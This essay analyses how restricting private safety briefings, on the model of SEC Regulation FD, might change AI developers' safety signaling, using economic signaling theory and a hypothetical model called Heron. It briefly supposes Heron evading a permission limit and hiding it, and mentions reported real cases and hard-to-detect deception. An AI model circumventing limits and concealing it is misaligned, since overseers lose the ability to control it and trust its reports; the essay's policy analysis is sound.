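# How Rules on Private Briefings Affect the Way AI Developers Signal Confidence in Safety

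## Who hears what about a model's safety

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before they release it. They publish some findings and share others only with selected officials, investors or outside testers. A private briefing is any disclosure of nonpublic safety information to a limited audience, whether through a meeting, a document or access to the model itself. Securities lawyers call it selective disclosure when some people get important information before, or instead of, everyone else.

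Since October 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD has restricted selective disclosure by companies listed on US stock markets. No known jurisdiction applies a similar general rule to AI safety. If one did, developers' public claims about safety would probably change, but it is not obvious how. A developer that could no longer reassure an official privately would still want to do so publicly. It might make a public promise that would be damaging to break, or it might only issue a press release.

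Safety confidence is how sure a developer is that a model will not cause serious harm. A developer can claim to be more or less sure than it is, so outsiders have to guess its actual confidence from what it says.

### One model, from training to release

In a hypothetical case, a developer partway through training a model called Heron saves and tests snapshots (copies of the model as it stands that day). The tests show that Heron is far better than its predecessor at finding security holes in software. A few dozen employees know this, and nobody outside the company hears anything. Those employees have little confidence that Heron is safe, mostly because they have not had time to learn much.

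Next, staff start using Heron for their own work. Anthropic's staff began using a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, on February 24, 2026. According to the model's system card, early signs worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before allowing wide internal use. Anthropic had never done this before. Daily use turns up things that tests miss. Suppose Heron's developer finds that the model twice got around a limit on its permissions and then hid what it had done. Anthropic reported rare cases of roughly this sort in its own models.

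The first outsiders involved are government testers. Heron's developer has an access agreement, which lets a government body test a model, often before release and in confidence. That body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so a few officials may learn what Heron can do without its usual safeguards, which no customer will ever see.

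Private evaluators get different information than other audiences do. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its write-up before publication.

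Heron's investors hear about the model at around the same time, in a funding meeting. The chief executive tells them that Heron is a major advance in cybersecurity, that testing went well and that it should be released by summer. They see no test logs. They mainly want to know whether Heron will sell, and whether a scandal or a government order could stop sales.

Selected customers may be the next to hear about a model. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to partners for defensive security work, in a program called Project Glasswing. It named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and gave access to more than 40 other organizations. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, so one company can hear about a model as a shareholder and try it as a customer.

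The public hears last, on release day, when Heron's developer publishes a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment. Readers can compare the card with the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also publishes reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

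These documents can run to hundreds of pages, but they leave a lot out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers can rarely tell from public information the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. A member of the public who reads that Heron's risk is "low" does not know what the officials saw or what the chief executive told the investors.

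### Safe, dangerous, careful

A developer talking about Heron could be trying to convey that the model is safe, that it is dangerously capable, or that the company will act carefully. People routinely confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A claim that a model is safe applies to one model at one time, and the developer can revise it. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

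A developer can say without contradiction that a model has dangerous capabilities and that it is safe. OpenAI, for example, treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks. A weak model might be just as safe without safeguards because it can do less harm.

Carefulness is a trait of a company and bears on how it will act in the future. A careful developer can still release a model with a flaw that nobody found, and a careless developer can release a safe one by luck. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage avoids the word "safety" for what developers and states need to signal, because people often take it to mean avoiding accidents and he also wants to cover malicious use.

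Warnings cause the most confusion. "Heron can break into most operating systems" would alarm a bank regulator, but it could also help sell the model to the bank's security team. Anthropic wrote that the same abilities that made Mythos Preview valuable to defenders could also speed up attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

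In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this kind of suspicion is plainly wrong. He describes the cynical theory that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound capable enough for office work, then gives evidence against it. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed and before he worked in tech.

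That is a good answer on motive, but even a sincere warning about Heron can act as advertising, because an investor who hears it learns that Heron is powerful. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee that the audience believes the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyzes a mathematical case in which two competing labs each hold private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it. In this model, a lab that selects evidence to make its warning look more severe can undermine trust in what it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. These results describe an idealized race and are not based on data from real labs.

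### Talk, proof and cost

Economists sort messages by what, if anything, keeps the sender honest.

Cheap talk, in the sense used in Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), is a statement that costs nothing to make, cannot be checked and binds no one. "We take safety extremely seriously" is an example. Cheap talk can still be informative, depending largely on whether speaker and listener want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that it is worthless and the view that free communication generally leads to efficient results. If Heron's developer tells a government tester not to connect the model to a live network, the tester has good reason to believe the warning. There is less reason to believe the developer's claim that Heron is ready to sell, because the developer would profit from selling it.

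Verifiable disclosure is evidence that the recipient can check, so the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. One example is giving Heron to an evaluator who runs her own tests. Economists study such disclosures as "persuasion games", in which the worry is what the sender leaves out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) is about these games.

Whether a claim can be verified depends on who hears it and what access they have. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said its outside attack tests had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had described developers' claims as often too vague to assess. OpenAI's claim was specific enough, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the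 broken state of government evals* (2026), so everyone else had only OpenAI's word.

A costly signal is an action that is informative because a developer with a sound model can take it more easily than one with a flawed model. Suppose the developer of Heron publicly promises to withdraw it if a named laboratory breaks the model's safeguards within 90 days. A developer that trusts its safeguards expects to lose little by making this promise, but it would be foolish to make it knowing that the safeguards were weak.

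CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals a bit differently, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. It sorts them by how the cost falls:

- "tying hands" means making a public commitment that is embarrassing or expensive to abandon;
- "sunk costs" are priced in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities;
- "installment costs" fall due later, as with continuing verification of a system;
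- "reducible costs" come up front, but the sender can recover some of them over time, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Separating sound developers from flawed ones is useful, but a signal's expense alone proves little. If both can pay for a testing center equally easily, building one shows only that a company has money. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes that honest developers must also be able to afford the signal, or they will not send it either.

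Amodei's defense of Anthropic in October 2026 is a good test of the definition. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. One was to hold back Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but if he was right, the delay is decent evidence that Anthropic acts carefully. It is weak evidence that the models were safe, since a company with a more dangerous model would have had even more reason to wait.

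### Ways to restrict a briefing

A government that wanted to restrict private briefings could write at least three quite different rules.

A rule could ban private briefings to a given recipient outright. The nearest real case is a request with no legal ban behind it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, rather than to be fair to the public.

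It could instead require simultaneous publication through a fair-disclosure rule, under which a developer must tell the public, at once or promptly, whatever it tells certain private recipients. Regulation FD works this way for material information, which in US securities law means information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Under such a rule, Heron's developer could not tell investors about the model's hacking ability without also telling the public, so it might decide not to disclose it at all. Some details would also be risky to publish because they would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust because many safety details are legitimately confidential.

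The mildest option is to let the briefing stay private at the time but require a record of what the developer said, or publication at a later date. An executive who tells officials that Heron is worrying and tells the public that it is fine would then have to expect someone to compare the two statements. At present, outsiders struggle to get such records. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued the US government for documents about its voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement in September 2026. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

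Limits on who may use a model are separate from rules on private briefings. OpenAI narrowed the release of a new model in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The request limited which customers could use the model but did not restrict briefings. If anything, it widened the gap between insiders and everyone else, since fewer people could try the model for themselves.

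### Two predictions

Suppose a rule prevents the private meeting in which Heron's developer would have walked officials through its results. One prediction is that the developer will instead make public commitments that a competitor with a flawed model would not dare to copy, like the promise to withdraw. It still needs to convince those officials, and a bare public assurance would not be enough, because a competitor with a flawed model could give the same one.

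The rival prediction is that public statements will become less informative. A developer could be specific in a private meeting, but a public statement also reaches customers, competitors, attackers and plaintiffs' lawyers, so vague wording is safest. The developer may publish more than before but reveal less. It may also say nothing, which would leave the officials who used to get briefings worse off.

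Both stories are plausible, and each could be true of different companies under the same rule. Signaling models can show which conditions favor each story, but not which conditions hold in the AI industry.

Evidence on AI is thin and indirect. No fair-disclosure rule covers AI safety, so researchers can't compare what developers did before and after one. The best data come from securities markets, where the private information was mostly about earnings. An earnings forecast can be checked against the actual figure within months, while a claim that Heron will not help anyone build a weapon may go years without a clear test. Much of the private communication about AI safety is also hidden. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the US government's new process remained confidential.

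Outsiders learn about private doubts largely through leaks. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) recounts a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, which drew on more than two dozen sources. It said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released. The employees' views concern models that the public has not seen, so they do not contradict any published system card. To measure the gap between private and public claims, a researcher would need both kinds of claims about the same model, and so far outsiders usually get only the public ones.

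## When closing a private channel produces costly signals

If private briefings were banned, Heron's developer might respond with a costly promise or a vague press release. Which it chose would depend on incentives that economists worked out mostly between 1973 and 1989. Their models were about job applicants, salesmen and company managers, and assume that everyone reasons well about everyone else's motives. Applying them to AI is an extrapolation, and the numbers for Heron below are illustrations, not estimates.

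### Costs that tell developers apart

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could identify good workers before hiring them. In his example, weak applicants produce 1 and strong applicants produce 2. Education adds nothing to their output, but each unit of it costs weak applicants 1 and strong applicants 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Strong applicants enroll because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while weak applicants stay out of school because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Employers find that the graduates do produce more, and they keep paying them more.

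Education works as a signal here only because it is harder for weaker applicants to get. Spence also describes an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone) where employers assume the worst of anyone without a degree, so everybody gets one and employers learn nothing from it. Outside safety reviews could become equally uninformative if every developer commissions one because skipping it looks bad.

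The size of the signal matters too. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 units separates Spence's applicants, but a higher cutoff in that range costs the strong ones more without sorting them any better. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, it wouldn't separate them, because one unit isn't enough to deter weak applicants and three would cost strong applicants more than they gain.

Spence leaves reputation out because his applicants are numerous and rarely return to the market. AI developers are few and release models repeatedly, so an official who catches a developer lying can discount what it says next time. Developers' plain statements probably deserve a bit more weight than these theoretical models imply.

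### How much talk can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk from a sender whose preferences differ from the listener's. They found that the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, talk is more informative when the sender's and listener's preferences are closer.

Suppose Heron's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Officials want a response 0.1 stricter than the developer does, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. The developer could not credibly report exact figures, because it would understate them and officials would learn to correct for it. Its statements can distinguish at most two levels of risk, "low" for anything up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above that. If the gap between the responses the two sides want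 reaches 0.25, officials should ignore what the developer says.

So a vague public statement isn't always a dodge. Sometimes nobody would believe a sharper one.

### Silence about checkable facts

The logic changes when the audience can check the evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but he may say less than he knows. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because he would have said seven if there were seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by giving the full count. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman whose customer treats anything withheld as bad news.

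When a quality is too hard to check directly, Grossman's seller can offer a warranty against something easier to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers grow suspicious if he offers less than full coverage. The promise to withdraw Heron if its safeguards fail is a warranty of this kind.

Full disclosure often fails in practice. If it didn't, developers would already publish every checkable result, and a ban on private briefings would hardly matter. Milgrom gives one reason it fails. When a buyer can take in only a few of many facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman picks the most favorable ones. A developer choosing which of several hundred test results to put in a summary is in much the same position.

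Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to know when the salesman is hiding something. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) proposed that managers withhold some information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, because investors can't always tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. Suppose every count of apples is equally likely and half the sellers never looked in the box. Buyers would then value an unlabeled box at about 41 apples, and any seller who knew he had fewer would keep quiet. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer ran, so a developer that reports no result may simply not have run the test.

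Disclosure can also be expensive. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which managers release only news that is good enough to justify the cost, and a higher cost raises that threshold. If all the sellers know their counts and labeling a box costs as much as 5 apples, those with fewer than 10 stay silent. If labeling costs 20 apples, the cutoff rises to 40.

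This counts against a fair-disclosure rule. Heron's developer may lose very little by showing a test result to three officials, but publishing it also informs competitors and attackers. If publishing becomes the only lawful way to tell officials, the developer will tell them less.

### One speaker, two audiences

The models discussed so far have one kind of listener. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second, and its model comes closest to describing private briefings.

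A sender knows which of two states of the world is true. Two listeners do not, and each must choose between two actions, one suited to each state. The sender cares what both listeners do, but neither listener cares what the other does. Everything the sender says is cheap talk.

The sender gains v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2 if the first listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. For the second listener, the sender's gains are w₁ and w₂. If a gain is negative, the sender would rather lie to that listener in that state.

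- In private with the v listener, honest talk is possible only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero.
- In private with the w listener, it is possible only if w₁ and w₂ are both at least zero.
- In public, one statement reaches both, so v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ must each be at least zero.

It follows that a sender who would be honest with each listener privately would also be honest publicly, because adding numbers that aren't negative never gives a negative one. The reverse isn't true. A sender may be honest in public and in neither private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases:

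| Case | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Honest with both | Honest |
| One-sided discipline | Honest with one | Honest |
| Mutual discipline | Honest with neither | Honest |
| Subversion | Honest with one | Not credible |
| No communication | Honest with neither | Not credible |

In their business example, a firm talks to investors and to a rival that may enter its market. In private, the firm would always try to discourage the rival from entering, so the rival ignores it. The firm can be believable when it talks privately to investors. If the firm cares more about investors, the rival can learn something from its public statements, because lying to the rival would mean lying to investors too. If it cares more about keeping the rival out, investors can no longer trust what it says in public.

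Now suppose Heron may have a serious flaw. If it does, the developer gains 2 by telling officials, because they can help contain the problem. If it doesn't, the developer gains 1 by telling them so. The developer loses 1 if it admits a flaw to investors, so in private it would always deny one to them. If it admits the flaw publicly, it gains 2 from officials and loses 1 with investors. It therefore admits the flaw, and investors learn something they couldn't have trusted in a private meeting.

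If investors would react more harshly, so that admitting the flaw lowers the developer's payoff by 5, the developer would deny it in public. Officials know this, so they learn nothing from a public denial. If investors react mildly, closing the private channel therefore informs everyone else without leaving officials worse off, but if they react harshly, it leaves everyone ignorant, including officials who used to hear the truth. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about summit meetings, where negotiators might only posture if all their statements were public.

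#### "Powerful" for investors, "safe" for regulators

A developer that wants investors to believe Heron is powerful and regulators to believe it is safe seems a good candidate for mutual discipline. Suppose regulators equate power with danger, so calling Heron safe means calling it weak. The developer would tell investors that Heron was powerful and regulators that it was weak, whatever the truth, so neither audience should believe what it is told.

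In public, the developer has to tell investors and regulators the same thing. Suppose that if Heron is powerful, the developer gains 5 from convincing investors of this and loses 3 when regulators learn it too. If Heron is weak, the developer gains 4 from convincing regulators of this and loses 2 when investors learn it too. Either way, the developer comes out 2 ahead by telling the truth, so its public statement is credible even though its private ones were not.

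This works only if the value of a claim depends on whether it is true. If calling a model powerful were worth 5 with investors and calling it weak were worth 3 with regulators, whether or not the claims were true, the developer would always call its model powerful. That claim has to be worth less when the model is weak, perhaps because customers soon find out.

A more serious difficulty is that "powerful" and "safe" don't really conflict, as OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.6 illustrate. Claiming both pleases both audiences, so a developer with bad safeguards would also like to claim both, and making the claims in public does nothing to keep it honest. Having two audiences may keep a developer honest about how dangerous Heron would be without safeguards, but it does much less to keep the developer honest about whether the safeguards hold.

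The developer may also prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss reveals nothing, both may stay in the hope of getting it, but if the boss honestly announces the choice, one of them will leave. Suppose that when the developer says nothing, investors fund Heron as if it were powerful and regulators leave it alone as if it were weak. In the numbers above, the developer gets 5 from silence if Heron is powerful and 4 if it is weak, compared with 2 from honesty in both cases. The developer might then refuse to speak in public while making meaningless statements in private. Closing the private channel would stop those statements, but it wouldn't make the developer speak in public.

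#### More than two possible truths

With only two states, the sender reveals everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth fall anywhere on a scale. In their main example, public talk conveys as much as talk to a single listener whose bias is the average of the two listeners' biases. If one listener wants exactly what the sender wants and the other wants something very different, private talk is better, because the second listener's bias would make a public statement uninformative. If the two biases are equally large but in opposite directions, public talk can reveal everything and private talk nothing.

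They also find that combining public and private messages often conveys more than either alone. The public statement stops the sender from telling each listener a different lie, and private messages add detail. Requiring a public statement alongside each briefing could keep this advantage, which would be lost if briefings were abolished.

The result that honesty with each listener in private carries over to public talk depends on there being only two states. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) gives cases with three types of sender where private talk informs the listeners but no public statement is credible. The general idea has some experimental support, though not from AI. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) reports clear evidence from a laboratory game that adding an audience changes communication between a sender and the original listener.

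### What happens when the briefing is banned

Suppose everyone thinks Heron is sound with probability 0.6. The developer gets 6 if the audience believes Heron is sound and 0 if it believes Heron is flawed. If nobody signals, the audience keeps its estimate of 0.6, so the developer gets 3.6 whether Heron is sound or flawed.

The developer can hold back release while outsiders test the model. Each week of delay costs a sound developer 1 in lost sales. It costs a flawed developer 3, because the testers keep finding problems that it has to fix. A two-week hold would cost the flawed developer 6, which is all it would gain from being believed, so it has no reason to copy the sound developer. The sound developer pays 2 and keeps 4, which is more than 3.6.

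Spence's general condition is that the better type can gain from signaling if the share of bad types exceeds the ratio of the two costs. That holds here, because the share is 0.4 and the ratio is one third. A developer has less reason to signal when people already trust it. If the audience had started out 80% sure that Heron was sound, the developer would have earned 4.8 without signals and would have preferred not to signal.

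If the rules allow a confidential demonstration that only a sound model can pass, the sound developer prefers it to the hold. The demonstration costs 0.5 and earns 5, a little less than 6 because only officials and a few investors see it, so the developer nets 4.5. It won't do both, since adding the two-week hold would cost 2 and gain at most 1. Officials therefore learn that Heron is sound, but the public does not.

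In the best case for the hopeful prediction, the public hold returns when a rule closes that channel. The developer is 0.5 worse off, officials know as much as before, and the public now has the same information.

Whether closing the private channel produces a costly signal depends heavily on the testers. Suppose they can't find Heron's flaws, perhaps because the confidential demonstration relied on internal records that they never see. Then each week of delay reduces either type's payoff by 1. A flawed developer would copy any hold shorter than six weeks, and a six-week hold would cancel the sound developer's entire gain of 6, leaving it with 0 compared with 3.6 for doing nothing. Neither type therefore delays, and both give the same verbal assurance. Officials who knew the truth from the demonstration now have only a 60% estimate that the developer is sound, and the public has gained nothing.

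The same thing happens if the public can't see the hold. From outside, two weeks of testing can look like two weeks of fixing bugs or waiting for computer chips. The sound developer would lose 2 and change nobody's mind. It could announce the reason for the delay, but that is more cheap talk unless the testers confirm it. Even a visible hold may mean different things to different people. Officials might see it as a sign of care, and investors as a sign of trouble. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* raises this problem for public signals in general.

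A hold can also become an empty custom. If the audience assumes that any developer that skips a one-week hold is flawed, both types will hold. The sound developer earns 2.6 and the flawed one 0.6, which is still better than looking flawed. Both bear the burden of the hold, and the audience still can't tell them apart.

### What a developer could do in public

A hold is only one kind of costly signal. The four mechanisms in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* cover a wider range of public actions a developer could take. The last column of the table considers whether each would separate sound developers from flawed ones.

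| Mechanism | Possible AI signal | What it needs to be informative |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A promise to withdraw a model if a named laboratory breaks its safeguards | Someone who will punish a broken promise |
| Sunk costs | Paying up front for a large testing facility | A facility worth less to a developer with something to hide |
| Installment costs | Weekly holds, or continuing checks on how a data center uses its chips | Outsiders who can see each payment |
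| Reducible costs | Work on models that are easier to interpret | A sound developer that recovers more of the cost |

In 2023, CSET cited Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude as an example of a company signal. The case resembles Heron's hold. A company that delays a release loses sales each week, and outsiders learn from the delay only if they can tell that the product was ready and why the company held it back.

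Public promises are the obvious replacement for private assurances, but their value depends on enforcement, because developers can promise safety and then cheat. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled developers racing for a prize, where ignoring precautions is faster but may end in disaster. Developers can pledge to be safe or decline without penalty, but those who pledge and cheat face a sanction that slows them down. If ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, developers tend to ignore them against the common interest when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, pledges with sanctions improved safety significantly more than punishment alone.

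Even a well-enforced promise can weaken over time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the same four mechanisms to how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the promiser much stronger, and that intentions change, partly because leaders do. For the same reasons, a company might keep its promise to withdraw Heron while the model earns little but break it once the model earns billions or a new chief executive takes over.

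### Conditions for each prediction

Costly public signals will replace private briefings only if the cheapest signal that a flawed developer won't copy leaves the sound developer better off than talk would. If a sound developer pays 1 a week, a flawed developer must pay more than 2.5 a week with Heron at 60%, and more than 5 with Heron at 80%. The tests therefore have to be good, and better still for a developer that already has a good reputation. The audience must also be able to see and understand the signal, and if the signal is a promise, someone must be willing to enforce it.

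If those conditions fail, the developer can only talk or stay silent. Its public talk can still be honest if its audiences tempt it to lie in opposite directions, or if the audience it would be honest with in private matters more to it than the others. The talk becomes uninformative when the reaction of investors or customers outweighs any help officials could give. The developer is likely to stay silent when publishing is expensive, outsiders don't know what it has tested, or each audience already believes what the developer wants it to.

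One rule could therefore have different effects on different kinds of information about the same model. Safeguards against misuse are well suited to costly signals, because outsiders can attack them and a developer with weak ones risks an embarrassing failure. A hidden tendency to deceive is poorly suited if testers can't reliably find it, since a delay for testing would then burden developers of sound and flawed models about equally. A newly discovered flaw is the most worrying case. The developer may be willing to tell officials about it because investors won't hear, so a rule that requires it to tell both may lead it to conceal the flaw.

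## What the US fair-disclosure rule requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote Regulation FD to stop companies from giving important news early to favored analysts and shareholders. The rule covers what listed companies tell investors and market professionals, so a company can still brief a government agency in private. It would not force Heron's developer to choose between telling everyone about a flaw and telling no one.

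*Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release in which the SEC adopted the rule, sets out its requirements and the reasons for them. Under the rule, a company must publish material nonpublic information only when it, or someone acting for it, gives that information to a recipient on the SEC's list. Private meetings are allowed, and a company that gives no such information to anyone on the list has nothing to publish under this rule, although other securities laws may still require disclosure.

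### Who is speaking, and to whom

The regulation applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It excludes foreign governments and most foreign companies. A privately held AI developer is usually exempt too, regardless of how much it tells its investors.

Under the rule, a company's senior officials speak for it, meaning its directors, executive officers, and investor-relations and public-relations officers, as does any other employee or agent who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. In an example the SEC gives, a store manager who answers an analyst's questions about how business is going ordinarily doesn't trigger the rule. The same would be true of a Heron engineer who complained about the model to an analyst at a party, unless an executive had told her to. An employee who leaks information in breach of a duty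 to the company isn't speaking for it either.

The list of recipients has four groups:

- brokers and dealers, including the analysts who work for them;
- investment advisers and large institutional investment managers;
- investment companies, such as mutual funds, and hedge funds;
- holders of the company's own securities, if the company could reasonably foresee that they would trade on the information.

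The SEC first proposed covering disclosures to anyone outside the company. Commenters objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers, business partners and regulators, so the SEC narrowed the rule to people likely to trade or to advise others on trading. This change matters for anyone who wants to copy the rule for AI safety, because many of the outsiders who hear about a model's dangers are customers, officials and testers.

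Some recipients are both investors and business partners, as Amazon and Google are with Anthropic. The SEC's view is that even if a customer's representative happens to own shares, the company wouldn't ordinarily expect that person to trade on what they learned in a business conversation. If Heron's developer warned a cloud provider that owned shares in it about a security flaw so that the provider could protect its servers, the warning probably wouldn't trigger the rule, but giving the same warning to the provider's investment team might.

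### What counts as material

Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably think it important, a test the SEC took from court decisions. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect on the company. A 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt Heron's developer could therefore be material.

Materiality depends on what matters to investors. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that investors would care about it, for example because it would lead to lawsuits, a ban or lost sales. A worrying result might not be material if the model earns little, and a trivial bug could be material if it delays a flagship product by three months.

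Several commenters asked the SEC for a fixed list of material facts. The SEC refused, saying that any such list would cover too much or too little. It did name some subjects that companies should review carefully, including earnings, mergers, changes in management, and new products or discoveries.

Saying that nothing has changed can also be material. The SEC warned that a company probably breaks the rule if it privately tells an analyst that earnings will match the analyst's forecast. SEC staff later wrote in *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements Transition* (2010) that whether a company can privately confirm its own published forecast depends partly on how much time has passed and what has happened since publication.

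The same reasoning would apply to risk estimates. Suppose Heron's developer rates the model's risk as "low" in March, and in May its own testers find a way past the safeguards. If an executive privately tells a fund manager in June that the company is still comfortable with "low", that may be material news, so it would be safer to decline to comment.

### When and how to publish

The deadline for publishing depends on what the speaker knew. A disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. The company must then publish the information at the same time as it tells the private recipient. The SEC staff says a disclosure is intentional even if a chief executive goes into a meeting with no plan to reveal such information and decides to do so partway through.

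If the disclosure was not intentional, the company must publish the information promptly once a senior official learns of the disclosure and realizes, or recklessly fails to realize, that it was both material and nonpublic. "Promptly" means as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 24 hours afterward or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the official finds out at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the deadline is 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If the official finds out on Friday evening, the deadline is the start of trading on Monday.

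A company can make information public by submitting a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for reporting important events, or by another method reasonably designed to reach the public broadly. The SEC suggested issuing a press release, giving notice of a conference call and then letting the public listen to the call, though the company doesn't have to let them ask questions. A speech at an open shareholder meeting isn't enough unless the company also broadcasts it, and inviting a few reporters to a closed meeting doesn't make the meeting public. If a company uses one of its regular SEC filings, the SEC staff expect it not to bury the information or scatter it through the document. A similar condition would be useful for system cards, where one bad result can be buried in hundreds of pages.

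### Rewards for friendly analysts

One of the SEC's two main reasons for the regulation was fairness to ordinary investors. People who heard about poor earnings early could sell before the price fell, and the SEC thought this was much like insider trading.

The SEC's other reason, which matters more for AI safety, was its worry that managers could use private information as "a commodity" to gain the goodwill of chosen analysts and investors. An analyst who depends on private tips has a reason to write favorably about the company that supplies them. The SEC cited reports that companies had excluded analysts who published negative views from calls and meetings that other analysts could attend. Investors who wrote in support of the rule also pointed out that most analysts' recommendations were to buy.

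Signaling models usually assume the listener wants to learn the truth and act on it. But an analyst whom the company can reward or punish may learn the truth and still tell the public something rosier. This harms people who weren't in the meeting and rely on the analyst's published opinion.

An AI developer could have similar power over an outside evaluator. It decides who tests Heron before release and how much access they get, and it may not invite back an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. Regulation FD would do little about this, because it removes only one reward, early access to material information, and only for the types of recipients it lists. Even with analysts, a company can give its favorites more meetings and background detail, as long as it tells them nothing material that the public doesn't know.

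The SEC admitted it couldn't measure how common selective disclosure was, since companies don't do it openly. It relied on press reports, surveys of company staff and its own experience. It also received nearly 6,000 comment letters, the vast majority from individual investors, almost all of whom supported the rule.

### What the rule leaves out

Securities firms and lawyers warned the SEC that the rule would have a "chilling effect" because companies would respond by saying less to everyone. The SEC answered by narrowing the rule and limiting the penalties. The pessimistic prediction about AI developers resembles this warning.

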